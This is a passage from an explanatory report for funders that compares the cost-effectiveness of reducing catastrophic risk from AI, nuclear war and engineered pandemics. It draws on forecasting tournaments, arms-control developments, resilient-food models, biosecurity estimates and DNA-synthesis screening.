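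Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. More importantly, accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with a person's views on long-run risk. A funder therefore cannot yet use the track record to decide between 0.38% and 3%.

The institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, which has also underestimated AI progress. In an early round, both groups gave AI about a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2030. In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, as Scientific American reported. The question's rules may partly explain the low forecasts. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI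 Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute does, at least two years after publication.

The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that over nine months, both groups on the panel modestly raised their forecasts of how much AI will affect society by 2040. In the same round, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would reliably finish software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

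Some forecasts underestimated the pace of AI progress, but *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, overestimated it. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) thinks the danger depends heavily on how fast AI advances. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the panel's median estimate of the chance that an AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 is 2%. If by 2030 AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work, the median is 10%, and AI accounts for about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century. A funder who considered only these two futures, and thought them equally likely, would use 6%. None of these numbers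 can replace the 12% from 2022, which did not assume a particular speed of progress.

Faster AI could also raise the biological risk. In a 2025 memo, the institute reported that biology experts put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. Such an epidemic would usually kill far too few people to cause extinction, so the fivefold rise does not apply directly to the extinction figures.

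Further debate has not brought the two sides together on AI either. In the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger worked on the question together. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's estimate of 0.12%.

### How the ranking depends on the outcome and the date

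A funder might hope to rank the fields by multiplying each probability by the harm. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* does this with the superforecasters' medians, to see what the US government should pay for a 1% relative cut in each risk. For a nuclear catastrophe by 2050, the calculation runs as follows:

1. A 1.83% chance that 10% of the world's projected population dies gives about 17.8 million expected deaths, of which about 0.7 million are in the United States.
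2. Cutting the risk by 1% of its size saves about 7,000 of those American lives.
3. At $7 million each, a figure within the range that US agencies use for the value of preventing one death, those lives are worth $49 billion.
4. A discount rate of 3% a year, applied over the 28 years from 2022 to 2050, reduces that to $21 billion.

The same steps give $8.4 billion for AI. Changing the date or the outcome changes the comparison:

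| Value of a 1% relative cut, in billions of dollars | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 0.2 | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 9.7 | 21.0 | 11.0 |
| AI extinction | 0.02 | 3.4 | 10.5 |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

For catastrophe, nuclear work leads at every date, by a factor of almost 50 for 2030 but less than two for 2100. For extinction, nuclear work leads by ten to one for 2030, but AI leads by three to one for 2050 and five to one for 2100. If the field experts' forecasts for 2050 are used instead, 5% for an AI catastrophe and 3.4% for a nuclear one, the first two values for that year become about $58 billion and $39 billion, and AI takes the lead.

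These values are benefits, so they are the most worth paying for each cut, which might actually cost far less or far more. A 1% relative cut lowers the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 by 1.83 basis points, and that of an AI catastrophe by 0.73. Both values work out to about $11.5 billion per basis point of catastrophic risk, because the method assumes the same number of deaths in either disaster. The nuclear value is higher only because the forecast probability of a nuclear catastrophe is higher.

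The catastrophe rows assume that exactly 10% of people die, the lowest share that counts as a catastrophe. As a result, preventing AI extinction is worth more in the last column than preventing AI catastrophe, even though every extinction is also a catastrophe. If we count the small chance of extinction at its full toll, AI accounts for about 57 million expected deaths by 2100 and nuclear weapons for about 48 million, which reverses their order for that year. But the 10% floor probably understates deaths from nuclear war as well. If a full war killed 6 billion people, as Robock and colleagues estimate, even a modest chance of one would mean that nuclear weapons again account for more expected deaths than AI.

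The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar report that superforecasters and experts in the tournament would both have given AI the largest share of an extra $10,000. After the tournament, the institute asked how to divide $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything on these risks, and superforecasters gave the most to reducing nuclear risk. They may have thought work on AI risk was more underfunded than work on nuclear risk.

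### From a gap in risk to a gap in price

Suppose that in each field $100 million would remove 1% of the extinction risk. This is an invented figure, and real projects would differ, but holding it fixed isolates the effect of the forecasts:

price per basis point = $100 million ÷ (risk in basis points × 0.01)

| Price per basis point | Superforecasters | Experts in the field | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
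| AI | $263 million | $33 million | $10 million |
| Nuclear weapons | $1.35 billion | $182 million | $1 billion |
| Engineered pathogens | $10 billion | $100 million | $30 million |

The hundredfold gap over engineered pathogens becomes a hundredfold gap in price, from $100 million to $10 billion. It also changes the ranking: biosecurity is the worst buy of the three on the superforecasters' numbers and the second best on the experts'. (Ord's column prices existential risk, so his figures are not strictly comparable.)

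Clancy faced the same problem when he asked whether faster science is worth the risk that someone uses it to make a pathogen. He calculated that the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, using the experts' figure, speeding up science does more harm than good if humanity's future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. That threshold is vastly higher with the superforecasters' figure. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

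Medians also hide most of the disagreement. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* compares individual participants, leaving out the few who gave a risk of exactly zero. The remaining estimates of the chance of AI extinction by 2100 range from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to about 37% at the 95th. If $100 million again buys a 1% relative cut in the risk, the cost per basis point is about $1 trillion at the 5th percentile and less than $3 million at the 95th. The gap might be somewhat smaller in practice, because a person who thinks the risk is very high may also think it is hard to reduce.

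A funder who can't tell which forecasters to believe should average their risk estimates and then calculate a price, rather than average the prices. For engineered pathogens, giving equal weight to the superforecasters' 0.01% and the experts' 1% produces a risk of 0.505% and a price of about $198 million per basis point. Averaging the two prices would give $5.05 billion. Giving the experts only a 10% chance of being right still produces a risk of 0.109% and a price of about $920 million, less than a tenth of the superforecasters' price. High forecasts also pull the mean of many forecasts well above the median. Among all the tournament's participants, the mean annual forecast was about nine times the median for AI extinction and about 16 times the median for nuclear extinction. Using means would therefore make both fields look far cheaper, largely because of the most worried forecasters.

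## Nuclear weapons: arms control and crisis prevention

Governments own all nuclear weapons and decide when to use them, so a private donor can lower the risk only by changing what officials do or by helping people survive a war. The tournament forecasts give a cost of $182 million to $1.35 billion per basis point of extinction risk removed, but this relies on an invented assumption that $100 million removes 1% of nuclear extinction risk.

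Few estimates exist of the share of nuclear risk that $100 million would remove. The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), which looks for cost-effective causes, estimated that lobbying to limit arsenals removes 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ of nuclear risk per dollar, or 9% for $100 million. Vasco Grilo, who has written at length on nuclear extinction risk, guesses that the true effect is a hundredth as large, or 0.09%. The geometric mean of the two is about 1%, which is a reasonable working figure, though nobody has measured the effect.

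### Treaties after New START

Treaties can lower the risk by limiting warheads, which reduces the number of cities that could burn, and by requiring inspections, which give each side enough information about the other's forces that it need not plan for the worst. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, did both. It capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*.

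Modest cuts below such a cap would reduce the damage by less than their size suggests. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that 20% fewer warheads might mean only about 10% less harm, because the last weapons on a target list would hit places with fewer people and less to burn. Exchanging information may matter as much as the cap. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, warns that losing the data exchanges and regular dialogue encourages worst-case planning and misunderstanding.

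Donors can fund analysts to write a treaty proposal, but for the treaty to reduce risk, one government must adopt the proposal, a rival must agree to it, and both must comply. Suppose $10 million of research raises the chance of a successor treaty by half a percentage point, and that the treaty would cut extinction risk from nuclear war by a tenth. The research would then cut that risk by an expected 0.05% in relative terms. If the risk is 0.55%, as the nuclear experts forecast, this costs about $360 million per basis point of risk reduced. At the superforecasters' 0.074%, it costs about $2.7 billion.

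The chance of success looks low at present. New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia offered in September 2025 to keep observing the treaty's main limits for a year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea, but he later turned the offer down, and his administration called for arms control that includes China. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that by December 2026 the United States was still not negotiating with Russia or China.

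The leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no time frame and announced no plans for arms control talks, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times. Kimball, whose organisation campaigns for disarmament, calls the promise useful but far from enough. He notes that the same three countries, with Britain and France, have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results.

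China has long refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. In a small sign of movement, President Xi did not repeat that condition in his statement before the meeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump said China would stop building weapons if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own, which he called a hard thing to do.

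The stalemate makes it less likely that donor-funded research on a new treaty will lead to one soon. But the Federation of American Scientists also reports funding cuts at the US offices that would carry out a new agreement, so outside experts may have to do more of the preparation if the politics change. Waiting is also risky. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators on New START, warned senators that Russia could move ahead in a race to load extra warheads onto existing missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Kimball proposes that the five countries freeze the size of their forces while they negotiate.

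### Preventing a mistaken launch

Hotlines and regular contact between armed forces help when one side misreads an accident, an exercise or a false alarm. They do little to stop a leader who has already chosen war, so their value depends on how much of the risk comes from mistakes.

Estimates of that share are poor. Denkenberger and colleagues put the average chance of a full-scale war between the United States and Russia starting by mistake at 0.76% a year, based on an analysis of how false alarms could lead to an attack and the absence of any such war since 1975. Christian Ruhl's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* (2023), a guide for donors from Founders Pledge, cites an average of several estimates for a US–Russian nuclear war from any cause, which is 0.38% a year. A war started by mistake can't be more likely than a war from any cause, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

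Crisis communication is cheap, however, so even a small chance of success can make it worth funding. The mediation group Inter Mediate received $440,000 to strengthen crisis channels between pairs of nuclear-armed rivals, including the United States and China, and India and Pakistan. If mistakes cause half of the extinction risk, better channels would prevent one mistaken war in twenty, and a project on this budget has a 1% chance of producing such channels, then the project would remove an expected 0.025% of the risk. On the nuclear experts' forecast, that costs $32 million per basis point, less than a tenth of the cost in the treaty example. All three inputs are invented, and the 1% may be far too generous for one small project.

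Keeping AI out of launch decisions addresses a related danger. An AI system that interprets radar data or recommends a response could make a false alarm more convincing, or speed up a crisis until nobody has time to question the alarm or refuse to launch, as Arkhipov did in 1962. A donor can pay engineers and former officials to write rules for using such systems. Armed forces might adopt these rules, which would make a false alarm less likely to lead to a launch. Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, gave $500,000 to the Arms Control Association and two partners for practical recommendations of this kind, one of seven awards listed in its *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025).

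A treaty on AI in nuclear command would be hard to verify because inspectors can count missiles but can't easily confirm what software a rival runs in its command centres. Still, no government wants to start a nuclear war by mistake, so each has a reason to adopt good rules whatever its rivals do. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, which falls well short of a rule about nuclear weapons.

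### Limiting a war that has begun

Ruhl urges donors to pay more attention to what happens after the first nuclear weapon goes off. Bigger wars may do disproportionately more damage than smaller ones, and few funders work on stopping a small war from growing. In early 2024, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus estimated that if a nuclear attack kills anyone before 2050, there is a 39% chance of more than 100 detonations and an 11% chance of more than 1,000.

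If research on ending such wars lowers that 11% to 10%, the chance of a very large war falls by about 9%, provided a first attack is as likely as before. But leaders who believe they can keep a nuclear war small may be more willing to start one. A 10% increase in the chance of a first attack would cancel the whole benefit, because 1.1 × 10% = 11%.

That concern has become more pressing since August, when the Arms Control Association reported on new American guidance in *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). Ruhl suggests that one reason funders avoid such work may be that they believe it is dangerous. Some have begun to fund it anyway. The think tank New America received $650,000 to study whether deterrence can recover after a first use, and the Atlantic Council received $680,000, partly for wargames on how limited strikes affect escalation.

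### What private money can buy

Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* pools donations to pay for research that officials can use when a political opportunity opens, training for experts who may later work in government, and unofficial dialogues between rival countries. Some dialogues involve only private citizens ("Track 2"), while others also include officials ("Track 1.5").

The best case for such spending is that a small grant might redirect a large government budget. Ruhl's main example is Cooperative Threat Reduction, the American programme that helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle weapons after the Cold War. Philanthropists helped draw attention to the problem early, and the government then paid for the solution. But this is only one case, chosen from the famous successes, and the average return also depends on the proposals that governments ignored.

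Projects to reduce nuclear risk could clearly use more money. In January 2026, a consortium of foundations organised by Carnegie gave $5.44 million to 12 projects (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards*, 2026). Nearly 500 groups had applied. Longview, a member of the consortium, says the promising proposals totalled more than $68 million, so the awards covered about 8% of that. Nobody has published an estimate of how much risk the rejected projects would have removed.

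Foundation spending on nuclear issues has fallen far below its peak. The MacArthur Foundation, once among the largest funders, gave roughly $100 million to the field from 2015 to 2020. In 2021 it announced that it would leave after a final three-year programme of about $30 million. The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* gives totals for all foundations from a database of peace and security grants: $83.7 million in 2018, $33.5 million in 2020 and $27.2 million in 2021. Large multi-year grants may exaggerate these swings. Toma (2022) expected MacArthur's departure to leave a gap of about $5 million a year after 2023, even with new funders such as Longview.

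The consortium is partly an attempt to reverse the decline. It started with up to $10.2 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025). Carnegie also makes its own grants, and its *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) includes about $3 million that went to consortium projects. Counting that $3 million once, Carnegie and the consortium announced about $13.9 million in grants between October 2025 and January 2026. Other foundations also fund work on nuclear risk, so the total is higher.

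How neglected the field is depends on whose spending counts. 80,000 Hours guessed that total spending on reducing nuclear risk, adjusted for quality, is between $1 billion and $10 billion a year, most of it from governments. Grilo takes $4 billion as the average. Founders Pledge put philanthropic spending at about $47 million a year between 2014 and 2020. With logarithmic returns, a funder who counts only foundations will estimate a marginal cost of reducing risk 86 times lower than one who also counts governments. The lower figure is defensible for work governments won't pay for, such as criticism of their own launch policies, but it would be badly misleading for securing nuclear material, which governments already fund heavily.

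### Could a nuclear war end humanity's future?

The size of the risk causes a much larger disagreement. In 2024 Grilo calculated that nuclear war has a 5.93 × 10⁻¹² chance of causing human extinction in a typical year between 2025 and 2050, or about one in 170 billion. He multiplied three numbers:

1. The yearly chance that somebody detonates a nuclear weapon in war is 1.31%. This comes from a Metaculus forecast of 29% before 2050.
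2. If that happens, there is a 4.22% chance that the world can no longer grow enough food. Grilo simulated a million wars with different numbers of detonations, targets and amounts of smoke. He counted food as insufficient if the smoke left less than 1,910 kilocalories per person per day in the second year, even with equal sharing, no household waste and people eating all the edible animal feed.
3. If food is insufficient, the chance of extinction is one in a million. Grilo chose this because a typical mammal species lasts about a million years.

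The product is 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰. Grilo made a separate estimate of 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ from the death tolls of past wars. His final figure is the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product).

The amount of smoke is very uncertain. Grilo used two published results that differ by a factor of almost 70 for the same explosive power, but the third step matters more. The usual lifespan of a mammal species reflects how often species die out in general, whereas the calculation needs the chance of extinction during a worldwide famine. Grilo replies that people are normally much safer than other mammals, so a famine would make their situation comparable to that of an ordinary species. This is an analogy, and the true chance could be far from one in a million in either direction. Luke Oman, a co-author of an early study of nuclear winter, guessed that the chance of extinction is between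 0.001% and 0.01% for a war that puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. His guess is 10 to 100 times Grilo's number, but it is for a more severe winter than the one at which Grilo begins to count food as insufficient.

Some people would probably survive because food would be unequally distributed, leaving some with enough even if the world average fell too low for survival. In one climate study that Grilo cites, Australia would produce 24% more of its major crops and fish than usual in the second year of the most severe nuclear winter scenario.

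The geometric mean is also a questionable basis for spending. If a funder gives the two estimates equal weight, the expected risk is their ordinary average, about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 47 times Grilo's result. Any serious chance that the whole model is wrong would raise the expected risk much further. Grilo says the one-in-a-million figure already allows for unknown dangers, and doubts that they could account for nearly all of the risk.

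Carl Shulman, an existential risk researcher, agrees with Grilo that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly and that Ord's estimate is too high. But he thinks most of the existential risk from nuclear war is indirect. A large war could wreck international cooperation and weaken liberal democracy. Governments might release secret arsenals of biological weapons after defences against disease had broken down. If the war destroyed the economies of Russia and the NATO countries shortly before someone built very powerful AI, China might dominate the world, and a single dictator's values might become permanent.

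Shulman puts no number on these harms, but other people have tried. Denkenberger and colleagues asked researchers how much of humanity's long-term potential a full-scale nuclear war would destroy on average, and the mean answer was 42%. Anders Sandberg, one of the co-authors, used a mean of 7%. To turn such figures into prices, take the 0.38% yearly chance of a US–Russian nuclear war, which adds up to about 25% by 2100, and treat a 7% expected loss as a 7% chance of losing everything. Suppose again that $100 million removes 1% of the risk:

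| What a nuclear war would do | Existential risk by 2100 | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Direct extinction only, at Grilo's yearly rate | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $2.2 quadrillion |
| Destroy 1% of humanity's potential (invented) | 0.25% | $400 million |
| Destroy 7% (Sandberg) | 1.75% | $57 million |
| Destroy 42% (survey) | 10.5% | $9.5 million |

On Grilo's view, nobody should fund nuclear work to prevent extinction. But the direct effect is so small that even slight confidence in Shulman's argument greatly lowers the expected cost. A funder who gives the second row a 1% chance of being right, and otherwise accepts Grilo's number, should expect to pay about $40 billion per basis point. That is still expensive, but it is less than 1/50,000 of Grilo's $2.2 quadrillion.

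Grilo replies that the chance that a nuclear war leads to a permanent AI dictatorship might be below 10⁻⁸ this century, which would put the cost above $100 trillion per basis point. He also argues that a funder worried about permanent dictatorship should work on that problem directly, since most paths to it probably involve no nuclear war. The second reply seems stronger, because his 10⁻⁸ is a guess about politics with even less evidence behind it than the famine calculation.

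The two men's advice to funders differs less than their arguments do. Shulman would give most marginal money to AI, and has favoured spending less than 1% as much on nuclear work as on AI. He thinks that an unusually effective way to prevent nuclear war would be worth funding to benefit future generations as well as people alive now, but that such opportunities are extremely scarce.

### Resilient foods compared with AI safety

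Funding for resilient foods, which need little or no sunlight, would pay for research, pilot factories and government plans. After a nuclear war, factories and farms would start producing these foods, so fewer people would starve and governments would be more likely to survive. This assumes that most industry outside the war zone still works. A disaster that cut off electricity, such as a severe solar storm, would require different preparations.

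Denkenberger and colleagues estimated the value of this work with a Monte Carlo model, which draws a value for each uncertain input from a range and combines the values into one result. The model repeats this up to 32,000 times to show how the results vary. They built two versions. Denkenberger supplied most inputs for the first and took others from the survey, while Sandberg chose the inputs for the second.

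| Input (approximate mean) | Denkenberger and survey | Sandberg |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of research and planning | $80 million | $40 million |
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Years for which the preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Share of humanity's potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the preparation prevents | 30% | 20% |

Multiplying the means gives a rough idea of the result. In Denkenberger's version there is about an 11% chance of war within 20 years, and 0.11 × 0.42 × 0.30 is about 1.4%, or 140 basis points, for $80 million. That comes to less than $0.6 million per basis point. Sandberg's inputs give about $0.9 million. The full model also counts smaller food shortages, in which the world loses about a tenth of its harvest. In the published ranges, converted here into dollars per basis point, the middle 90% of results run from:

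- $50,000 to $50 million for resilient foods with Denkenberger's inputs and the survey
- $125,000 to $3.3 million for resilient foods with Sandberg's inputs
- $10 million to $5 billion for AI safety

The figures for foods are averages over the whole programme, and later dollars would do less good than earlier ones. The first version of the model gives about 84% confidence that the 100 millionth dollar spent on foods does more good than a dollar spent on AI safety, and Sandberg's version gives 93%. Both versions give at least 98% for the next dollar at the time of the study, when the field had received less than $1 million.

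These percentages describe uncertainty within the model, and the inputs may be biased. Denkenberger heads the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a charity that works on such foods. Grilo was an ALLFED contractor when he made his much less favourable estimate. ALLFED sent the survey to 32 researchers, and only eight answered, including two of the paper's authors. Four respondents had ties to ALLFED. The authors acknowledge that this could make the foods look better than they are, and that the questions presupposed harm from a war and some benefit from preparation. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, had the paper reviewed, and the authors replied in *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations* (2023).

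In the paper's test, AI safety comes out ahead only if the three to five most important inputs move to their pessimistic ends together. The test covers only the paper's chosen ranges, and in Denkenberger's version the pessimistic end for the potential lost in a nuclear war is 1%. Replacing the mean of 42% with one in a million, Grilo's estimate of the chance of extinction in a global famine, would raise the rough cost from less than $0.6 million to more than $200 billion per basis point, and AI safety would come out far ahead. The comparison therefore depends on the same disagreement about indirect harm that divides Grilo and Shulman.

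The AI side of the comparison is also out of date. The authors put spending on AI safety at about $10 million a year, compared foods with AI safety at a margin of $3 billion in total, and cited GPT-3, a 2020 language model, as a sign of progress. By 2023, Grilo counted about $114 million a year. More spending would tend to lower the value of the next dollar for AI safety, but AI systems are now far more capable, which may mean a higher risk and less time to reduce it. Faster progress would also weaken the case for foods, since the authors expect advanced AI either to destroy humanity or to provide better ways to survive a famine.

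Grilo and Shulman both favour judging much of this work by ordinary cost–benefit analysis, counting the benefits to people alive today. Denkenberger and colleagues cite a cost of $0.20 to $400 per life saved by resilient foods in smaller food shortages, compared with $16 to $12,000 for AI safety. CEARCH rated the foods less favourably. It estimated that a pilot study of one such food would save years of healthy life 14 times as cost-effectively as the best global health charities, and that lobbying for smaller arsenals would do so 5,250 times as cost-effectively. Even after Grilo's hundredfold cut to the lobbying estimate, lobbying would be almost four times as cost-effective as the pilot study.

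## Biological threats: health systems and control of DNA synthesis

Only governments have nuclear weapons, but a laboratory or a small group might one day be able to start an engineered pandemic. A funder can try to keep dangerous material from people who might misuse it, or help societies contain an outbreak. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017), which deals with containment, is the best-known attempt to estimate the cost-effectiveness of either approach.

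Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge reasons to doubt that a disease could kill everyone. It would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and defeat every countermeasure, and natural pathogens often spread less well as they become deadlier. But disease has wiped out some amphibian species and a species of rat, and European diseases killed up to 98% of some Native American peoples. No existing pathogen combines all the worst traits, but they worry that biotechnology could make such a combination possible. They also note that in most years of the last century, at least one state ran a biological weapons programme.

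### Three estimates of extinction risk

Human extinction has no precedent, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk in three ways, using a survey, a study of research accidents, and the death tolls of past attacks and wars.

The survey took place at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. The median participant gave an engineered pandemic a 2% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and a natural one 0.05%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use these figures as the top and bottom of a range, although they are estimates of different risks. Better health systems would help against both, so it would make more sense to add the figures, for a total of 2.05%. Attendees were probably more worried than most people, and the organisers did not correct for this. The survey's 2% for engineered pandemics is 200 times the superforecasters' figure from 2022.

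The accident model covers research on pathogens that could start a pandemic. A risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the yearly chance that an accident in such research in the United States causes a global pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie built on that range:

1. They doubled it, because Gryphon judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk as accidents.
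2. They multiplied it by four, on the assumption that a quarter of the relevant research happens in the United States. This gives a yearly chance of 0.016% to 0.8%.
3. They assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end in an existential catastrophe, which brings the yearly risk to between 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ and 8 × 10⁻⁷.

They call the one in 10,000 "somewhat arbitrary" and deliberately low. The 2022 tournament implies a higher probability. Clancy reports that superforecasters gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity by 2100. Their estimate for extinction was 0.01%, which implies about one extinction for every 400 such disasters. Using one in 400 would make the accident model's risk 25 times higher.

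The third model relies on a pattern called a power law, which earlier researchers had found in the death tolls of wars and terrorist attacks. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. For terrorism with biological or chemical weapons, that factor is about three, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.5:

chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people = (5 × 10⁹)^−0.5 ≈ 0.000014

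Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that there is one attack a year and that one in ten attacks of that size would lead to extinction. This gives a yearly extinction risk of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. A similar calculation for biological warfare, with an exponent of 0.41 and a new war every two years, gives 5 × 10⁻⁷.

This calculation extrapolates from attacks with at most thousands of casualties to one with billions of deaths, so small changes in its assumptions can greatly alter the result. With an exponent of 0.6 instead of 0.5, the terrorism figure would be nine times lower. The formula also assumes that every attack kills at least one person, but of the 42 bioterrorism incidents that Gryphon counted between 1972 and 2014, only the American anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone. Counting only deadly attacks would lower the figure about fortyfold. The figure could also be too low because, as the paper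 points out, past attacks cannot reflect how much easier biotechnology may make future ones.

### $250 billion for better health systems

To price a reduction in these risks, Millett and Snyder-Beattie needed an intervention with a known cost. The World Bank had estimated that bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years, and would prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. Such systems detect outbreaks sooner, and they can treat symptoms even when no vaccine or drug exists. Allowing for maintenance and upgrades, the authors put a century of this protection at about $250 billion. They then used the formula

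cost per life-year = C ÷ (N × L × R)

where C is the cost, N the expected number of disasters in a century, L the life-years lost in each one, and R the share of the risk that the spending removes. For extinction they set L at 10¹⁶, based on a population of 10 billion that would otherwise last about 1.6 million years. (The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised the paper for taking such a long future for granted.) They set R at 1%. With the survey's 2% risk, the cost per life-year is $250 billion ÷ (0.02 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01), or $0.125.

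The price of a basis point does not depend on the length of the future, so L drops out:

dollars per basis point = C ÷ (N × R × 10,000)

| Model | Extinction risk over a century | Cost per life-year | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 | $125 billion to $5 trillion |
| Power law | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $18 trillion to $50 trillion |
| Accidents and misuse | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $31 trillion to $1,600 trillion |

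The last figure is more than ten times the world's annual economic output. The cost per life-year looks low only because the calculation counts 10¹⁶ future life-years.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed a 1% cut in risk, far below the World Bank's 20%, because anyone trying to cause extinction would probably design a pathogen to overcome medical treatment. That reasoning supports a low number but not 1% in particular. If the true cut were 10%, every price in the table would be a tenth as high, and if it were 0.1%, ten times as high. A 1% cut here costs 2,500 times the $100 million assumed in the earlier price tables. At the biology experts' 2022 risk estimate of 1%, the health programme costs $250 billion per basis point, and at the superforecasters' 0.01%, $25 trillion.

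The programme is also an odd choice for a funder worried about extinction, because the World Bank designed it to protect people and animals from ordinary disease, and most of its benefits lie there. Clancy reports that superforecasters gave a natural pathogen a 3.62% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100, and an engineered one a 4% chance. If we add these probabilities and assume that each disaster kills 80 million people and that better health systems prevent a fifth of such disasters, the programme saves about 1.2 million expected lives, at roughly $205,000 each. That is far below the value that American agencies put on preventing a death, so governments should pay for the programme anyway, and they would get any reduction in extinction risk at no extra cost. A private donor would save many more lives by spending the same money on malaria prevention.

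Millett and Snyder-Beattie conclude that reducing extinction risk is at least 100 times as cost-effective as standard biosecurity work. In their closest comparison, saving a life-year costs $1,600 when they count extinction and $250,000 when they count attacks that kill up to 100,000 people. But both figures describe the same $250 billion programme, so the ratio shows only that most of the programme's value comes from the worst cases if future generations count fully. This does not imply that a project aimed at preventing extinction would outperform a different project aimed at smaller attacks.

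The case also weakens if distant generations count for less. With a 5% yearly discount rate, the cost per life-year rises to between $1,300 and $52,000 under the survey model, and to at least $190,000 under the other two. The paper treats $100,000 as a reasonable limit in rich countries, and only the survey model's estimates fall below it.

They recommend further research before anyone spends large sums, and mention some much cheaper options. In 2017 the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, had a staff of three and cost less than $1 million a year to support. The equivalent body for chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million. Closing that gap for a century would cost about $7.6 billion. To match the health programme's cost per basis point of risk reduced, the larger staff would need to achieve only a 0.03% relative reduction in extinction risk.

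### Screening DNA orders

Researchers order custom-made DNA from companies to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and treatments, but someone could also use it to build a pathogen. Companies that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those known to be dangerous and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Screening is a form of means restriction, which prevents harm by limiting access to the materials, tools or knowledge needed to cause it.

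The fullest plan for screening is *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds projects in this field, wrote it. With research partners, they examined more than 200 other points at which someone could interrupt the making of a biological weapon, and found none as promising as screening. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and an order reveals who the customer is and what they want. The market is also small enough to regulate. About 200 companies sell gene-length DNA, and about 70% of them are in the United States, China and the European Union.

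IFP's best-known finding is that screening meaningfully reduces the risk only when roughly 80% of providers do it. This comes from a model in which a would-be attacker goes through a series of steps, each with its own probability. The attacker may give up or be arrested before ordering, find a company that doesn't screen, or place an order that a company catches and reports. An attacker who fails but remains free can try again. In this model, raising coverage from 10% to 20% barely helps, but the benefit grows quickly above 50–60%, provided that screening works well and attackers can't tell which companies screen.

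IFP describes 80% as a target and says nothing special happens at exactly that level. The result also depends on how attackers would behave, which is hard to estimate because there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. IFP draws an analogy with hidden tracking devices in American cars. Thefts fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars to avoid. But a person who wants to kill millions may be much less afraid of arrest than a car thief who wants money.

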